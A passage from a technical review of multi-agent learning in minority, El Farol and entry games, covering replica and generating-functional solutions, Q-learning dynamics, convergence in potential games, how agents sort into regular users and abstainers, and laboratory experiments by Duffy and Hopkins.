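An agent's own impact matters even in a large population, although a single choice changes A by only 1 and A is typically about √N. An agent chooses between tables by their average payoffs over about P signals. The other agents' contribution to a payoff is about √N in size, but its sign varies from signal to signal, so its average is of order √(N/P), which doesn't grow with N at fixed P/N. The agent's own impact always has the same sign, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and the two effects are of similar size. Across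 the population, N corrections of order 1 change the function that the population minimises by an amount of order N, the same order as H and σ².

Below α_c, H is zero throughout a connected region of possible states, so it doesn't favour any of them over the others. The bonus term, however small, favours the states in which agents stick to one table. In the simulations, volatility changed smoothly with η at α ≈ 0.63 but dropped suddenly at α ≈ 0.079 as soon as η was positive. Marsili and colleagues note that the drop can be several orders of magnitude when fast learners are herding.

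Challet describes the same contrast in the game without signals, where slow naive learners with equal starting scores end up choosing between the two sides at random with equal probability. With any positive η and an even number of agents, the population instead splits into two equal halves that always choose opposite sides, and σ² is zero.

Marsili and colleagues show that the correction also benefits the individual, whose payoff never falls as η rises from 0 to 1 if the others' behaviour stays the same. An agent with η above 1 also sticks to one table, but early luck may decide which one.

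Whether agents account for their own impact also determines whether the origin of the signal matters. For naive agents, using the record of recent winning sides as the signal makes little difference, because their random choices take the record through all its possible values. If η = 1, choices are deterministic and the record falls into a cycle of about √P signals. Agents then face far fewer signals, which lowers the effective α and makes coordination easier.

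### Generating functionals and the effective agent

The replica method works only if learning minimises some function, and it describes only the final state. Generating functional analysis describes the learning process itself. The calculation combines the probabilities of all possible score histories into one function, whose derivatives give averages such as the mean choice in a given round. It then averages this function over all possible strategy tables. As N goes to infinity, the N linked equations become a single equation for one typical agent.

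Heimel and Coolen, in *Generating Functional Analysis of the Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game*, derived it for a simplified version in which agents update their scores only after averaging over all the signals, and always use the table with the higher score. If q is half the difference between an agent's two scores, then

q(t+1) = q(t) − α Σ R(t,t′) sgn q(t′) + √α · noise(t),

where the sum runs over all updates t′ up to t, and sgn q(t′) is +1 or −1 depending on the table the agent used then.

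The sum is a memory term. When an agent uses a table, it slightly changes the payoffs, the others react, and their reaction affects the agent later. R describes how this effect develops over time. The noise represents the fluctuations that the rest of the population causes. R and the noise both depend on the correlation C(t,t′), which compares the tables that agents use at times t and t′, and the response G(t,t′), which is the effect of a small push at time t′ on choices at time t. In matrix form, R is the inverse of 1 + G, and the covariance of the noise is R(1 + C)Rᵀ, where the 1 added to C is a matrix whose entries all equal 1.

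C and G aren't known in advance. They must match the functions obtained by averaging the equation's solutions over many draws of the noise. Each draw represents one agent in the original population, so the equation describes both frozen and fickle agents.

Frozen agents, which always use the same table, make the long-run behaviour solvable. For such an agent, the memory term pushes against that table with a constant strength of α/(1 + χ) per update, which is the population's reaction to the agent's own impact. The agent can stay frozen only if the constant part of its noise outweighs this push. Since the noise is normally distributed, this condition gives the share of frozen agents, which is the same as in the replica solution.

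Heimel and Coolen recovered the same equation for Q0 and the same critical value, 0.33740, without using a function that learning minimises. In simulations with 4,000 agents, the frozen share and the long-run correlation closely match the theory above α_c. Volatility is harder to calculate because it also depends on short-term correlations between the choices of fickle agents. Heimel and Coolen's approximation gives about 0.42N at α = 1 in their version of the game, while the replica formula, which treats the agents' random choices as independent, gives 0.35N for the standard game.

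Theorists have since extended the method to updates after every round and to signals that record past winners. *Generating functional analysis of batch minority games with arbitrary strategy numbers* extends it to any number of tables. *Dynamics of the Batch Minority Game with Inhomogeneous Decision Noise* lets agents differ in how randomly they choose, and finds that randomness added to the score difference does not move the transition. *Broken ergodicity and memory in the minority game* applies the method to agents who correct for their own impact.

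### Below the critical value

Below α_c, neither method gives a full solution, even for logit learners. Many combinations of table use bring H to its minimum of zero, and the agents' starting scores help decide which one they reach. Marsili and Challet explain why the influence of these scores never fades. Each signal can change the agents' score differences only along one fixed direction, so P signals provide P directions. If there are more fickle agents than signals, some combinations of their score differences keep their starting values.

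The learning speed Γ affects volatility only below α_c. Above α_c, each agent's scores fluctuate independently of the others'. Below it, the fluctuations are correlated and add to the volatility. The strength of the noise in turn depends on the volatility, so theorists have to calculate the two together. Marsili and Challet did this numerically at α = 0.1, and their results agreed with direct simulations.

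They also estimated the learning speed at which herding starts. With payoffs divided by N, as in the game without signals, it is

Γ_c = 4 / ((1 + √α)²(1 − Q0)).

For agents with equal starting scores, this threshold approaches 4 as α goes to zero. That is twice the threshold in the game without signals, because only half of the agents have a choice at any given signal. Agents who start with strong preferences have a higher Q0, so they can learn faster before they herd.

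The outcome at small α therefore depends strongly on how fast agents learn and on their initial scores. If learning is very slow and all scores start equal, the equations give σ²/N ≈ 0.44 at α = 0.1, four times the value at α_c. If agents instead start with very strong preferences, σ²/N falls in proportion to α, so adding agents to a game with a fixed number of signals doesn't increase their total loss. If Γ is large, σ²/N grows in proportion to 1/α, as it does when crowds form.

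The generating-functional method has the same difficulty. Its long-run solution assumes that the effect of a small push dies out, so that the total response χ is finite. Below α_c the effect never dies out, and frozen agents' score differences no longer grow steadily. The effective-agent equation remains exact, but *The Minority Game*, an overview of the physics, notes that theorists can extract only certain quantities from it, and only above α_c. One can compute the behaviour step by step, but Challet points out that round t requires inverting a t × t matrix.

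Heimel and Coolen did find approximate solutions for α close to zero. In one, many agents switch tables at every update and σ² grows like 1/α. In the other, almost all agents are frozen and σ² shrinks in proportion to α. The first solution exists only if the agents' initial q is below about 0.242. Simulations are consistent with this value, but Heimel and Coolen lacked the computing power for a conclusive test.

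The same restriction affects later work that relies on H. For example, *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (2014) minimises H for a population divided into groups, but considers only α above the critical value and Γ close to zero. In 2013, Chakraborti and colleagues wrote that the region below α_c could not yet be fully analysed. Slow forgetting removes the effect of the starting scores, but also eliminates the frozen agents that the long-run solution depends on. Physicists have fully solved a modified game, the spherical minority game, in which agents can use any weighted combination of their two tables instead of picking one.

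## Q-learning and how it differs from logit learning

The exact solution covers agents who score every table after every round, whether or not they used it. Q-learning needs only the payoff of the option the agent chose, so it suits a driver who took one road and never finds out how long the other would have taken. Q-learning also changes how fast the agent's scores move and, in some games, whether they settle.

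### The update rule

A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q_a of what each option a pays. After choosing a and receiving a payoff r, it makes the change

Q_a → Q_a + κ(r − Q_a)

and leaves its other estimates alone. The step size κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest payoff. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *The Dynamics of Q-learning in Population Games*, use a version of El Farol in which going out pays 1 if less than 60% of the population goes and −1 otherwise, while staying at home pays 0. With κ = 0.1, someone who values going at 0.5 lowers the estimate to 0.35 after a crowded evening and raises it to 0.55 after a pleasant one.

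If the best choice depends on circumstances, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state s, and its estimates also count future payoffs:

Q(s,a) → Q(s,a) + κ[r + δ max_b Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the next state and max_b Q(s′,b) is the agent's highest estimate in that state. The discount factor δ (0 ≤ δ < 1) sets how much the future matters. An agent that earns 1 in every round with δ = 0.8 ends up with an estimate of 5, because 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. The state can be last week's attendance, the agent's own last choice or what its neighbours did. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, too little information in the state hurts performance, while too much can exceed what agents can remember and learn.

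For a single agent in an unchanging environment, Q-learning converges to the correct values under known conditions. With many learners, each agent's environment includes the others, who keep changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are stationary but not when they are learning.

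Q-learners usually choose by softmax or epsilon-greedy. Softmax applies the logit rule to the estimates, so the probability x_a of choosing a is proportional to exp(ΓQ_a). An epsilon-greedy agent picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the highest estimate. With two options and ε = 0.1, it takes the one with the lower estimate 5% of the time, however large the gap between the estimates. A softmax agent with Γ = 3 takes the lower one 49% of the time if the gap is 0.01 and 5% of the time if the gap is 1. The equations below assume softmax because its probabilities change smoothly with the estimates.

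### Four differences from logit learning

A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the option it chose, so it learns about the bar only by going there. One advantage is that its estimated payoff from going therefore includes the effect of its own attendance, which naive logit learners ignore.

A Q-learner's estimates are weighted averages of past payoffs, whereas logit learners without forgetting add payoffs up. The payoff from n uses ago has weight κ(1 − κ)ⁿ, so old payoffs fade and an estimate stays within the range of payoffs the agent can receive. A small lasting advantage of one option therefore leaves a Q-learner's estimates only slightly apart, while it eventually decides a logit learner's choice. Q-learning matches the weighted-average form of forgetting with λ = κ, except that a Q-learner updates only the option it uses, so it forgets an option's old payoffs only when it uses that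 option again.

Because the estimates stay bounded, exploration never stops as long as Γ or ε is fixed. With two options and payoffs between −1 and 1, the estimates differ by at most 2, so a softmax agent with Γ = 3 chooses each option at least once in about 400 rounds on average. Such an agent can't freeze as agents do in the exact solution. Programmers often reduce exploration over time, which restores something like freezing on a schedule they set.

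A Q-learner with states can also make its choices depend on past outcomes. Agents in the standard minority game can do this too if the signal is the record of winning sides, but they only choose between a few fixed tables that map signals to choices. A Q-learner fills in its own table and can learn any mapping from states to choices. If the state is its own last choice, for example, it can learn to go to the bar every other week. The disadvantage is that it updates each table entry only when the state for that entry comes up.

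### Rarely chosen options keep old estimates

Suppose an agent chooses option a with probability x_a, and let u_a be the option's average payoff given what the others currently do. With probability x_a the estimate moves by κ(r − Q_a), which is κ(u_a − Q_a) on average. Otherwise it doesn't move. The expected change per round is therefore

κ x_a (u_a − Q_a).

When the game has states, an estimate changes only when its state occurs, so the expression is also multiplied by how often that state occurs. In *Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games*, Geng, Barfuss and Chen derive such an expression for agents who play with their neighbours on a network. They also show that when κ is small, the frequencies of the states stabilise quickly while the estimates change slowly.

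Because of the factor x_a, some mistakes last much longer than others. Take an El Farol agent with κ = 0.05 and Γ = 3 whose estimate is −1 for going and 0 for staying at home, so that it initially goes with probability 4.7%. If the bar is pleasant every week from now on, the agent needs 14 visits to raise its estimate for going to 0. These take about 98 weeks on average because it seldom goes at first. An agent with an estimate of +1 for a bar that is now always crowded also needs 14 visits to lower it to 0, but makes them in about 19 weeks. Q-learners correct excessive optimism quickly because they act on it, while excessive pessimism keeps them from gathering the evidence against it. This delay grows steeply with Γ. At Γ = 10, the pessimistic agent waits an average of 22,000 weeks before its first visit.

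### Frequency adjustment and smooth Q-learning

One remedy is to divide the step size by x_a, so that the agent makes larger corrections to options it seldom chooses. Leslie and Collins used this idea in 2005, and Kaisers and Tuyls built on it in 2010 with an algorithm called frequency-adjusted Q-learning. Its step size is κ multiplied by the smaller of b/x_a and 1, where b is a constant below 1. With κ = 0.1 and b = 0.1, an agent that goes out 90% of the time uses a step of 0.011 for going and 0.1 for staying at home. Each estimate then closes 1% of its remaining gap per round on average. The algorithm equalizes the speeds by slowing updates for the common option, and estimates for options chosen with a probability below b still lag.

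If every estimate moves at the same speed and the steps are small, the estimates follow dQ_a/dt = κ(u_a − Q_a), where κ now includes the constant b. Under softmax, ln x_a equals ΓQ_a minus a quantity that is the same for all options. The growth rate of x_a is therefore Γ times the amount by which dQ_a/dt exceeds its average over the agent's options. Inserting the equation for the estimates, and replacing ΓQ_a with ln x_a, gives smooth Q-learning:

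(1/x_a) dx_a/dt = κΓ(u_a − ū) − κ(ln x_a − Σ_j x_j ln x_j),

where ū is the agent's average payoff. The payoff term alone is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which options that pay more than average become more common. Logit learners in the exact solution follow the same equation. The other term comes from forgetting, and it raises the probability of rare options and lowers that of common ones. It is the effect of adding a reward for entropy, −Σ_j x_j ln x_j, which is greatest when all options are equally likely. An agent can keep going out 90% of the time only if going pays ln 9/Γ more than staying at home, which is 0.73 at Γ = 3.

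Smooth Q-learning is thus logit learning with forgetting, in the limit of small steps. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) lists papers that study the same dynamics under the names Boltzmann Q-learning, logit response or exponential reinforcement learning. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021) compares smooth Q-learning with experience-weighted attraction, a model from behavioural economics with a parameter for how strongly people count payoffs from options they did not choose. When people count those payoffs in full, the model's update matches the one the paper calls Q-learning, up to a constant factor. A paper on "Q-learning dynamics" may therefore be about agents who learn from every option in every round.

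Agents can also approximate smooth Q-learning by learning in batches. They keep their probabilities fixed for many rounds and then update each estimate with the average payoff of that option. Earlier work by Barfuss found good agreement with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds but not with smaller ones, and even 1,000 rounds take about 19 years in a game played once a week.

### The same resting points

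In plain Q-learning, the estimates stop changing on average when κx_a(u_a − Q_a) is zero for every option. Softmax keeps every x_a above zero, so each estimate Q_a must equal the option's true average payoff u_a, which makes x_a proportional to exp(Γu_a). Smooth Q-learning has the same rest points, because it stops changing when Γu_a − ln x_a is the same for all options, which also means that x_a is proportional to exp(Γu_a).

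Since the payoffs depend on everyone's choices, this condition has to hold for all agents at once, and a state where it does is called a logit equilibrium. Every game with finitely many agents and options has at least one. For example, consider a large population where staying at home has a payoff of 0 and going to the bar has a payoff of 0.6 − x, where x is the share of agents who go. In the logit equilibrium, 57% go at Γ = 10 and 59.6% go at Γ = 100. Attendance is slightly below the 60% capacity because exploration moves it towards an even split.

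A discount factor doesn't move the resting points if there is only one state. It adds the same amount, δ times the highest estimate, to the value of every option, and softmax depends only on the differences between values. So plain and smooth Q-learning have the same resting points, but they differ in the path a population takes, how long it takes, and sometimes whether the resting point is stable. With a fixed κ, real Q-learners also never rest completely, because each new payoff moves an estimate a little.

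### Convergence in congestion games

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that smooth Q-learning converges to logit equilibria in all weighted potential games, even if the agents' step sizes and exploration rates differ. A potential game has a single function of everyone's choices, the potential, which changes by as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches. In a weighted potential game, the two changes are proportional, and the factor may differ between agents.

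*Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* (2025) notes that all congestion games are potential games. The potential for a set of roads is minus the sum, over all roads, of each road's cost with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to its present number. When a driver changes roads, the sum loses the last cost on the old road and gains the next cost on the new one, so it changes by the same amount as that driver's own cost. If drivers value a minute of delay differently, the game becomes a weighted potential game.

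In the minority game without signals, the potential is −A²/2. When an agent in the majority of a 4–1 split switches sides, A falls from 3 to 1 and the potential rises from −4.5 to −0.5. The agent's payoff rises by the same 4 points, from −3 to +1. The group's total loss is A², so raising the potential reduces the loss.

The proof starts by giving each agent a bonus equal to its exploration rate, T = 1/Γ, times the entropy of its choice probabilities. Smooth Q-learning is then the replicator equation for the game with bonuses. An agent's bonus depends only on its own probabilities, so the new game still has a potential:

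expected original potential + Σ_k T_k × (entropy of agent k's choices).

This quantity's rate of change is a sum over agents, in which each term is a positive constant times the variance of the payoff, including the bonus, across the agent's options. A variance can't be negative, so the quantity rises until each agent's options have equal payoffs with the bonus included, which happens only at a logit equilibrium. The quantity plays the same role as the predictability H in the exact solution, with the sign reversed. In the minority game, smooth Q-learners minimise half the volatility minus the entropy terms.

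Leonardos and Piliouras write the payoff term without κ, which corresponds to giving the newest payoff full weight. The exploration rate is then the forgetting rate divided by Γ, instead of 1/Γ.

The potential matters because replicator dynamics do not converge in every game. According to *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024), they converge in potential games, cycle in zero-sum games and are chaotic in some other classes. If a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the population reaches. For two-player coordination games, in which the agents want to match each other, Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a temporary phase of exploration, even by one agent, can raise or lower the eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

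The theorem assumes continuous time, so agents can't overshoot. In discrete rounds, logit learners with equal scores and a Γ above the herding threshold overshoot by switching sides together, whereas the same population converges to an even split under the continuous equation. The theorem also assumes that agents respond to expected payoffs, averaged over the others' random and independent choices, rather than to the outcome of one round. This is a good approximation only if κ is small enough for each estimate to average over many rounds. Finally, it assumes that agents update all their options at the same speed, which plain Q-learners don't do.

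*On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games* (Dumett and Cominetti, 2018) studies drivers who learn only from the road they took. Each driver has their own Γ, and the step sizes shrink over time, for instance as 1/t. The paper cites an earlier theorem that guarantees convergence to a single resting point if, for every driver, the sum of all the other drivers' Γ values, multiplied by the largest delay one extra car can cause, is less than 2. If 101 drivers have the same Γ and an extra car adds at most one minute, Γ must be below 0.02 per minute for the theorem to apply. With Γ at 0.02, a driver who believes one road is ten minutes faster takes it only 55% of the time. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) remarks that a condition of this type for a related rule becomes very hard to meet as the number of players grows.

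Dumett and Cominetti work out what happens beyond this limit for two drivers and two roads. Suppose each road takes one minute for a single driver and two minutes for both. Below Γ = 2, the only resting point is for both drivers to choose between the roads with equal probability. Above 2, that point is unstable, and two stable ones appear in which the drivers favour different roads. At Γ = 3, one driver takes the first road 93% of the time and the other takes it 7% of the time. The pair converges to a resting point from almost every starting point. In this game, the even split loses stability at the same Γ under smooth Q-learning, so neglected options affect the drivers' path to a resting point and how long they take to reach it, but not the stability of the even split.

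### Where the smooth approximation fails

In larger populations and other games, the approximation can predict the wrong outcome. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the update frequency and to smooth Q-learning describing an agent only by its choice probabilities, although agents with equal probabilities can hold different estimates. Suppose one El Farol agent estimates both options at 0 and another estimates both at 1, with Γ = 3 and κ = 0.1. Each goes out half the time. After one pleasant evening out, which pays 1, the first agent raises its estimate for going out from 0 to 0.1 and then goes 57% of the time. The second agent's estimate is already 1, so it still goes 50% of the time.

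They replace the probabilities with the density f of agents at each combination of estimates. As agents learn, the density moves like a fluid:

∂f/∂t = −κ Σ_a ∂/∂Q_a [f x_a (u_a − Q_a)].

The velocity of the fluid is the expected change derived above, and averaging the choice probabilities over f gives the payoffs. The equation allows for any smooth distribution of starting estimates but needs a population of at least several hundred. In one test, agents chose between two products whose payoffs changed partway through. The replicator model predicted that everyone would adopt one product, but everyone adopted the other in all 100 simulations.

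*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that the approximation can fail with only two agents. The agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other agent receives 0. This is also a potential game, because a potential of 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for one defector and 3 for two matches the change in an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone switches action. Smooth Q-learning must therefore converge. With Γ = 1 and κ = 0.01, it takes a few hundred rounds to reach the only logit equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates about 23% of the time.

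Plain Q-learners with a discount factor of 0.8 instead ended up oscillating. In one run, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48. They soon reached a lopsided state, stayed there for about 70,000 rounds and then began to oscillate, without ever settling. In another run, which began at 0.9 and 0.7, they seemed to have learned to cooperate, but after about two million rounds they drifted into the lopsided state and then began to oscillate.

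To explain this, Goll and colleagues built a deterministic model that moves each estimate by its expected change, including the factor x_a. It tracks all four estimates because the two choice probabilities aren't enough to predict the next step. The model reproduces the long plateaus and the oscillations.

The long phase of cooperation occurs because the agents underestimate the value of defecting. While both agents cooperate, the estimate for cooperating climbs towards 15, since 3 + 0.8 × 15 = 15. Defecting would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, but the agents hardly ever try it, so its estimate stays close to its low starting value. If this estimate is 15 below the one for cooperating, an agent defects about once in three million rounds. This state is metastable, meaning it lasts a very long time without being an equilibrium. No metastable phase appeared when all estimates started at 25, the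 most an agent could ever earn. Each choice then returned less than its estimate, so the agents kept trying the alternative.

The oscillations arise because the estimates lag behind the other agent's behaviour. Suppose agent 2 almost always defects. Its estimate for cooperating slowly catches up, and it begins to cooperate more. This makes both of agent 1's options more valuable, but agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises first and it almost stops cooperating. That lowers the value of defecting for agent 2, so agent 2 cooperates even more. The roles are now reversed, and the process repeats.

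The equilibrium doesn't move as the discount factor rises, but when Γ = 1 it becomes unstable at about 0.75. Above this value, any difference between the two agents grows into a persistent cycle. Without discounting, all the paths that Goll and colleagues computed for Γ = 1 ended at the logit equilibrium. They add that similar problems can occur without discounting in games with more agents, such as public goods games.

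The trap behind the metastable phase can also occur in El Farol. Suppose an agent starts with both estimates at 0 and a discount factor of 0.8, and the bar is pleasant for a long time. Its estimate for going rises towards 5. Staying at home is worth 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4, but if the agent never tries it, that estimate remains at 0. The estimated advantage of going is then 5 instead of 1, and with Γ = 3 the agent stays at home once in about three million weeks instead of 5% of the time. Goll and colleagues recommend checking all the estimates as well as the choice probabilities, because a slow drift in an unused estimate may be the only visible sign that the population has not settled.

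## How learners split into regular users and abstainers

Learners who start alike can split into some who always use the resource and others who never do, a state that identical agents can't reach by reasoning. Chance gives each agent a slightly different history. Learning rules that use only the payoffs an agent actually received enlarge the resulting differences, but the naive logit rule, in which agents ignore their own impact, does not.

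### What agents learn from their own payoffs

In the minority game without signals, let M be the sum of the other agents' average choices. An agent receives −1 − M on average when it plays +1 and −1 + M when it plays −1. A Q-learner estimates each option's reward by trying it, so both estimates include the −1 that comes from the agent's own impact. This −1 cancels out when the agent compares the estimates.

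Suppose the other agents are evenly divided, so that M = 0, and one agent plays +1 in 90% of rounds. If it is a Q-learner, its estimates for both sides approach −1, so its payoffs give it no reason to prefer either side. If it is a naive logit learner, each time it plays +1 its own choice makes +1 the larger side, so it assigns a payoff of −1 to +1 and a payoff of +1 to −1. When it plays −1, it does the reverse. Over many rounds, the payoffs it assigns average −0.8 for +1 and +0.8 for −1. The agent therefore overrates the side it seldom plays, moves back towards it, and stops favouring +1.

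The same difference shapes how a whole population behaves. Naive logit learners all add the same amounts to their scores, so the gap between any two agents' scores never widens, and forgetting shrinks it. Among Q-learners, if one agent leans towards +1 while the rest choose either action with equal probability, the others find +1 slightly more crowded and shift towards −1. The first agent doesn't count its own lean as part of the crowd it faces, so after the others shift, it gets a higher reward from +1 than from −1. It then leans further towards +1, which makes the others shift further towards −1.

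### Two agents and two resources

In the simplest case, two Q-learners choose between resources A and B. Each receives 0 if they choose differently and −2 if they choose the same one. This is the linear minority game with N = 2. If agent 1 chooses A in 55% of rounds, agent 2 receives an average of −1.1 from choosing A and −0.9 from choosing B.

With Γ = 2, agent 2 responds by choosing B 60% of the time. Agent 1's payoff is then about −0.8 from A and about −1.2 from B, so agent 1 raises its use of A from 55% to 69%. With Γ = 0.5, agent 2 chooses B only 52.5% of the time, and agent 1's use of A falls back to 51%. Each response multiplies a small deviation from 50% by about Γ, so the deviation grows if Γ is above 1 and shrinks toward zero if Γ is below 1.

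Above Γ = 1, the agents settle where each one's choice probabilities are the correct response to the other's. If agent 1 chooses A with probability (1 + m)/2 and agent 2 chooses it with probability (1 − m)/2, this requires m = tanh(Γm). At Γ = 1.1, one agent chooses A 75% of the time and the other 25%. At Γ = 2, they choose it 98% and 2% of the time. Dumett and Cominetti's two drivers play the same game, but their threshold is Γ = 2 because the stakes are half as large. Sharing a road adds one minute to each driver's trip, whereas here making the same choice lowers each agent's payoff by two points.

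The convergence theorem for smooth Q-learning explains why exploration restores coin-tossing. The learners climb towards a maximum of the expected potential plus T = 1/Γ times the entropy of their choices. In this game, full sorting raises the potential by 1 compared with coin-tossing, but coin-tossing has the most entropy possible, which adds 1.39T for the pair. The entropy term outweighs the gain from sorting at T = 2 but not at T = 0.5.

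### Larger populations

The argument extends to any number of agents. Let qᵢ be half the difference between agent i's two estimates, so that its average choice is mᵢ = tanh(Γqᵢ). Smooth Q-learning then gives

dqᵢ/dt = κ(−Mᵢ − qᵢ),

where Mᵢ is the sum of all the other agents' average choices. For a naive logit learner with the same rate of forgetting, the sum also includes mᵢ. Near the coin-tossing state, the gap between two Q-learners therefore grows at the rate κ(Γ − 1), while the gap between two naive logit learners shrinks at the rate κ. The threshold is Γ = 1 for any number of Q-learners.

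With 101 slow Q-learners and Γ = 2, there is a steady state in which 50 agents play +1 in 98% of rounds and 50 play −1 in 98% of rounds. The last agent finds both sides equally good and picks each with equal probability. The group loses about 9 points a round on average, compared with 101 if every agent picked that way and 1 if the agents always split 50 to 51.

Learning has to be slow because the population's total lean corrects itself much faster than individual differences grow. The correction rate is κ(Γ(N − 1) + 1). If this rate exceeds 2, the correction in discrete rounds overshoots by more than the original error. With 101 agents and Γ = 2, agents who update both estimates in every round start to herd when κ exceeds about 0.01.

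The threshold also depends on how payoffs scale with the population. If payoffs are divided by N, as in much of the physics literature, an agent's own impact is 1/N and agents sort only if Γ exceeds N. In a model with infinitely many agents, sorting cannot arise in this way.

### Proofs for entry games

Economists have proved that sorting occurs in the entry game, in which entering a market with capacity c earns r(c − m) more than staying out when m players enter. Duffy and Hopkins study a rule that Erev and Roth used to describe behaviour in experiments. Players add each payoff to the score of the option they chose. They then choose each option with probability proportional to its score, not to the exponential of its score. A player with a score of 30 for entering and 10 for staying out enters with probability 75%. All payoffs must be positive to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1.

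Let yᵢ be player i's probability of entering and Qᵢ the sum of that player's two scores. Apart from terms that become negligible, the expected change in yᵢ per round is

(1/Qᵢ) yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) r(c − 1 − Σ yⱼ),

where the sum covers the other players. The capacity appears as c − 1 because the player's own entry takes up one place. Apart from the factor 1/Qᵢ, this is the replicator equation.

Duffy and Hopkins first show that a potential rises as play follows this expected motion, so play can't cycle forever and has to approach a resting point. They then show that every resting point at which several players randomise is unstable. Near the equilibrium in which everyone enters with the same probability y, raising one player's probability slightly doesn't change that player's own incentive to enter, but lowers every other player's incentive equally. If all players learn at the same speed, a change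 shared by everyone dies out at a rate proportional to a(N − 1), where a = ry(1 − y), while differences between players grow at a rate proportional to a. This makes the equilibrium a saddle, a point that attracts in some directions and repels in others.

Randomness in learning eventually pushes play off any path that leads into the saddle, so with probability one the players end up in a pure equilibrium, in which each of them always enters or always stays out. The proof requires that c is not a whole number, because otherwise one player can be indifferent and there are infinitely many equilibria.

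Their second result is for a version of stochastic fictitious play (also called smooth fictitious play) in which the foregone payoffs include the player's own impact. The expected motion has the same pull towards an even split as in smooth Q-learning. If Γ is large enough, play converges to a state near one of the pure equilibria, in which each player occasionally departs from their usual choice. Both rules therefore lead to sorting. Only stochastic fictitious play uses foregone payoffs, but under both rules the payoffs for each option include the player's own impact.

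In *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (2002), Hopkins had already shown that the expected motion of both stochastic fictitious play and reinforcement learning with some experimentation is the replicator equation plus a disturbance. In many cases they therefore lead to the same long-run behaviour. A mixed equilibrium that is locally stable under stochastic fictitious play is also locally stable under this reinforcement rule. The main identifiable difference is that stochastic fictitious play learns faster.

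Players can separate much more slowly under reinforcement learning than under stochastic fictitious play. In the game Duffy and Hopkins used in their experiment, both options pay about $8 near equilibrium, so a player's scores add up to about 800 after 100 rounds. The formula above then implies that the gap between two reinforcement learners' entry probabilities grows by about 0.04% per round near the symmetric equilibrium, compared with about 0.8% under stochastic fictitious play with Γ = 5. Luck in the first few rounds, when a single payoff can change the probabilities a lot, may separate reinforcement learners more than this slow drift does.

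Arthur's bar doesn't quite fit these theorems, because the value of going drops suddenly when the bar becomes crowded. In *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, Whitehead (2008) proved the corresponding result for such a bar. Going is worth G if the bar isn't crowded and B if it is, and staying at home is worth S, with G > S > B > 0. If everyone uses the Erev–Roth rule, the population converges with probability one to a pure equilibrium. Whitehead chose this rule because people who stay at home usually don't find out what they missed. Franke had applied reinforcement learning to El Farol in 2003, but used simulations.

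Whitehead's proof uses the fact that the bar is a congestion game and therefore has a potential. Sorting lasts, for example, when 60 regulars fill a bar with room for 60. They enjoy themselves, so their habit grows stronger. Anyone else who tries the bar becomes the 61st person, has a bad evening and is less likely to return. With 100 people, there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the regulars, and early luck helps determine which group becomes the regulars.

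These theorems describe play after infinitely many rounds, when scores accumulate forever and steps keep shrinking. They don't cover Q-learners with a fixed step size and fixed Γ, who never become completely regular. Duffy and Hopkins cite a result by Benaïm and Hirsch that, if players forget slowly enough, long-run play stays close to the outcome of learning with shrinking steps.

### Experiments with people

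Earlier experiments showed little sign of players sorting into regular entrants and abstainers. Erev and Rapoport (1998) had groups of 12 people play an entry game for 20 rounds. Duffy and Hopkins report that average entry approached the equilibrium level, and did so faster when players had more information. Individuals didn't settle into any equilibrium, although they alternated less between entering and staying out over time. Play also moved closer to the symmetric equilibrium in which everyone randomises.

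This is consistent with the theory, because play can move toward a saddle point before it moves away. With 12 players, the instability calculation implies that errors in total entry shrink 11 times as fast as differences between players grow. In a short experiment, the right number of people can therefore enter long before the same people enter each time.

Duffy and Hopkins ran a longer test with 54 students in nine groups of six. Each group played 100 rounds of one game with v = 8, r = 2 and c = 2.1. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 if one player entered, $8.20 each if two did and $6.20 each if three did. In a sorted group, two people always enter and four never do. Players received their payoffs from four randomly drawn rounds plus a $5 attendance fee.

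Three groups played under each of three conditions. With limited information, players saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing against other people. With aggregate information, they knew the payoff formula and learned after each round how many had entered. With full information, they also saw what each of the other five had chosen.

The Gini coefficient in the table measures how unequally the six players shared the entries. It is 0 if everyone enters equally often and 0.67 if two players make all the entries.

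| Information | Mean number of entrants, last 50 rounds | Gini coefficient, all 100 rounds | Gini coefficient, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.83 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Aggregate | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Full | 2.09 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Sorting became stronger under all three conditions, but only two groups, both with full information, reached a sorted state and kept it until the end, one from round 54 and the other from round 85. The third group with full information was sorted only from round 63 to round 69. The groups with limited information came close by the end, with three or four of the six players staying out at least 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. With aggregate information, four players in each group were still entering some of the time in the last 50 rounds.

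To see which rule people were using, Duffy and Hopkins estimated how each player's decision to enter depended on the average extra payoff the player had earned by entering in the past and the average extra payoff the player had missed by staying out. With limited information, players responded mainly to their own earnings, as in reinforcement learning. With aggregate or full information, players could observe the payoffs they had missed, and these clearly affected their decisions, while their own earnings added almost nothing.

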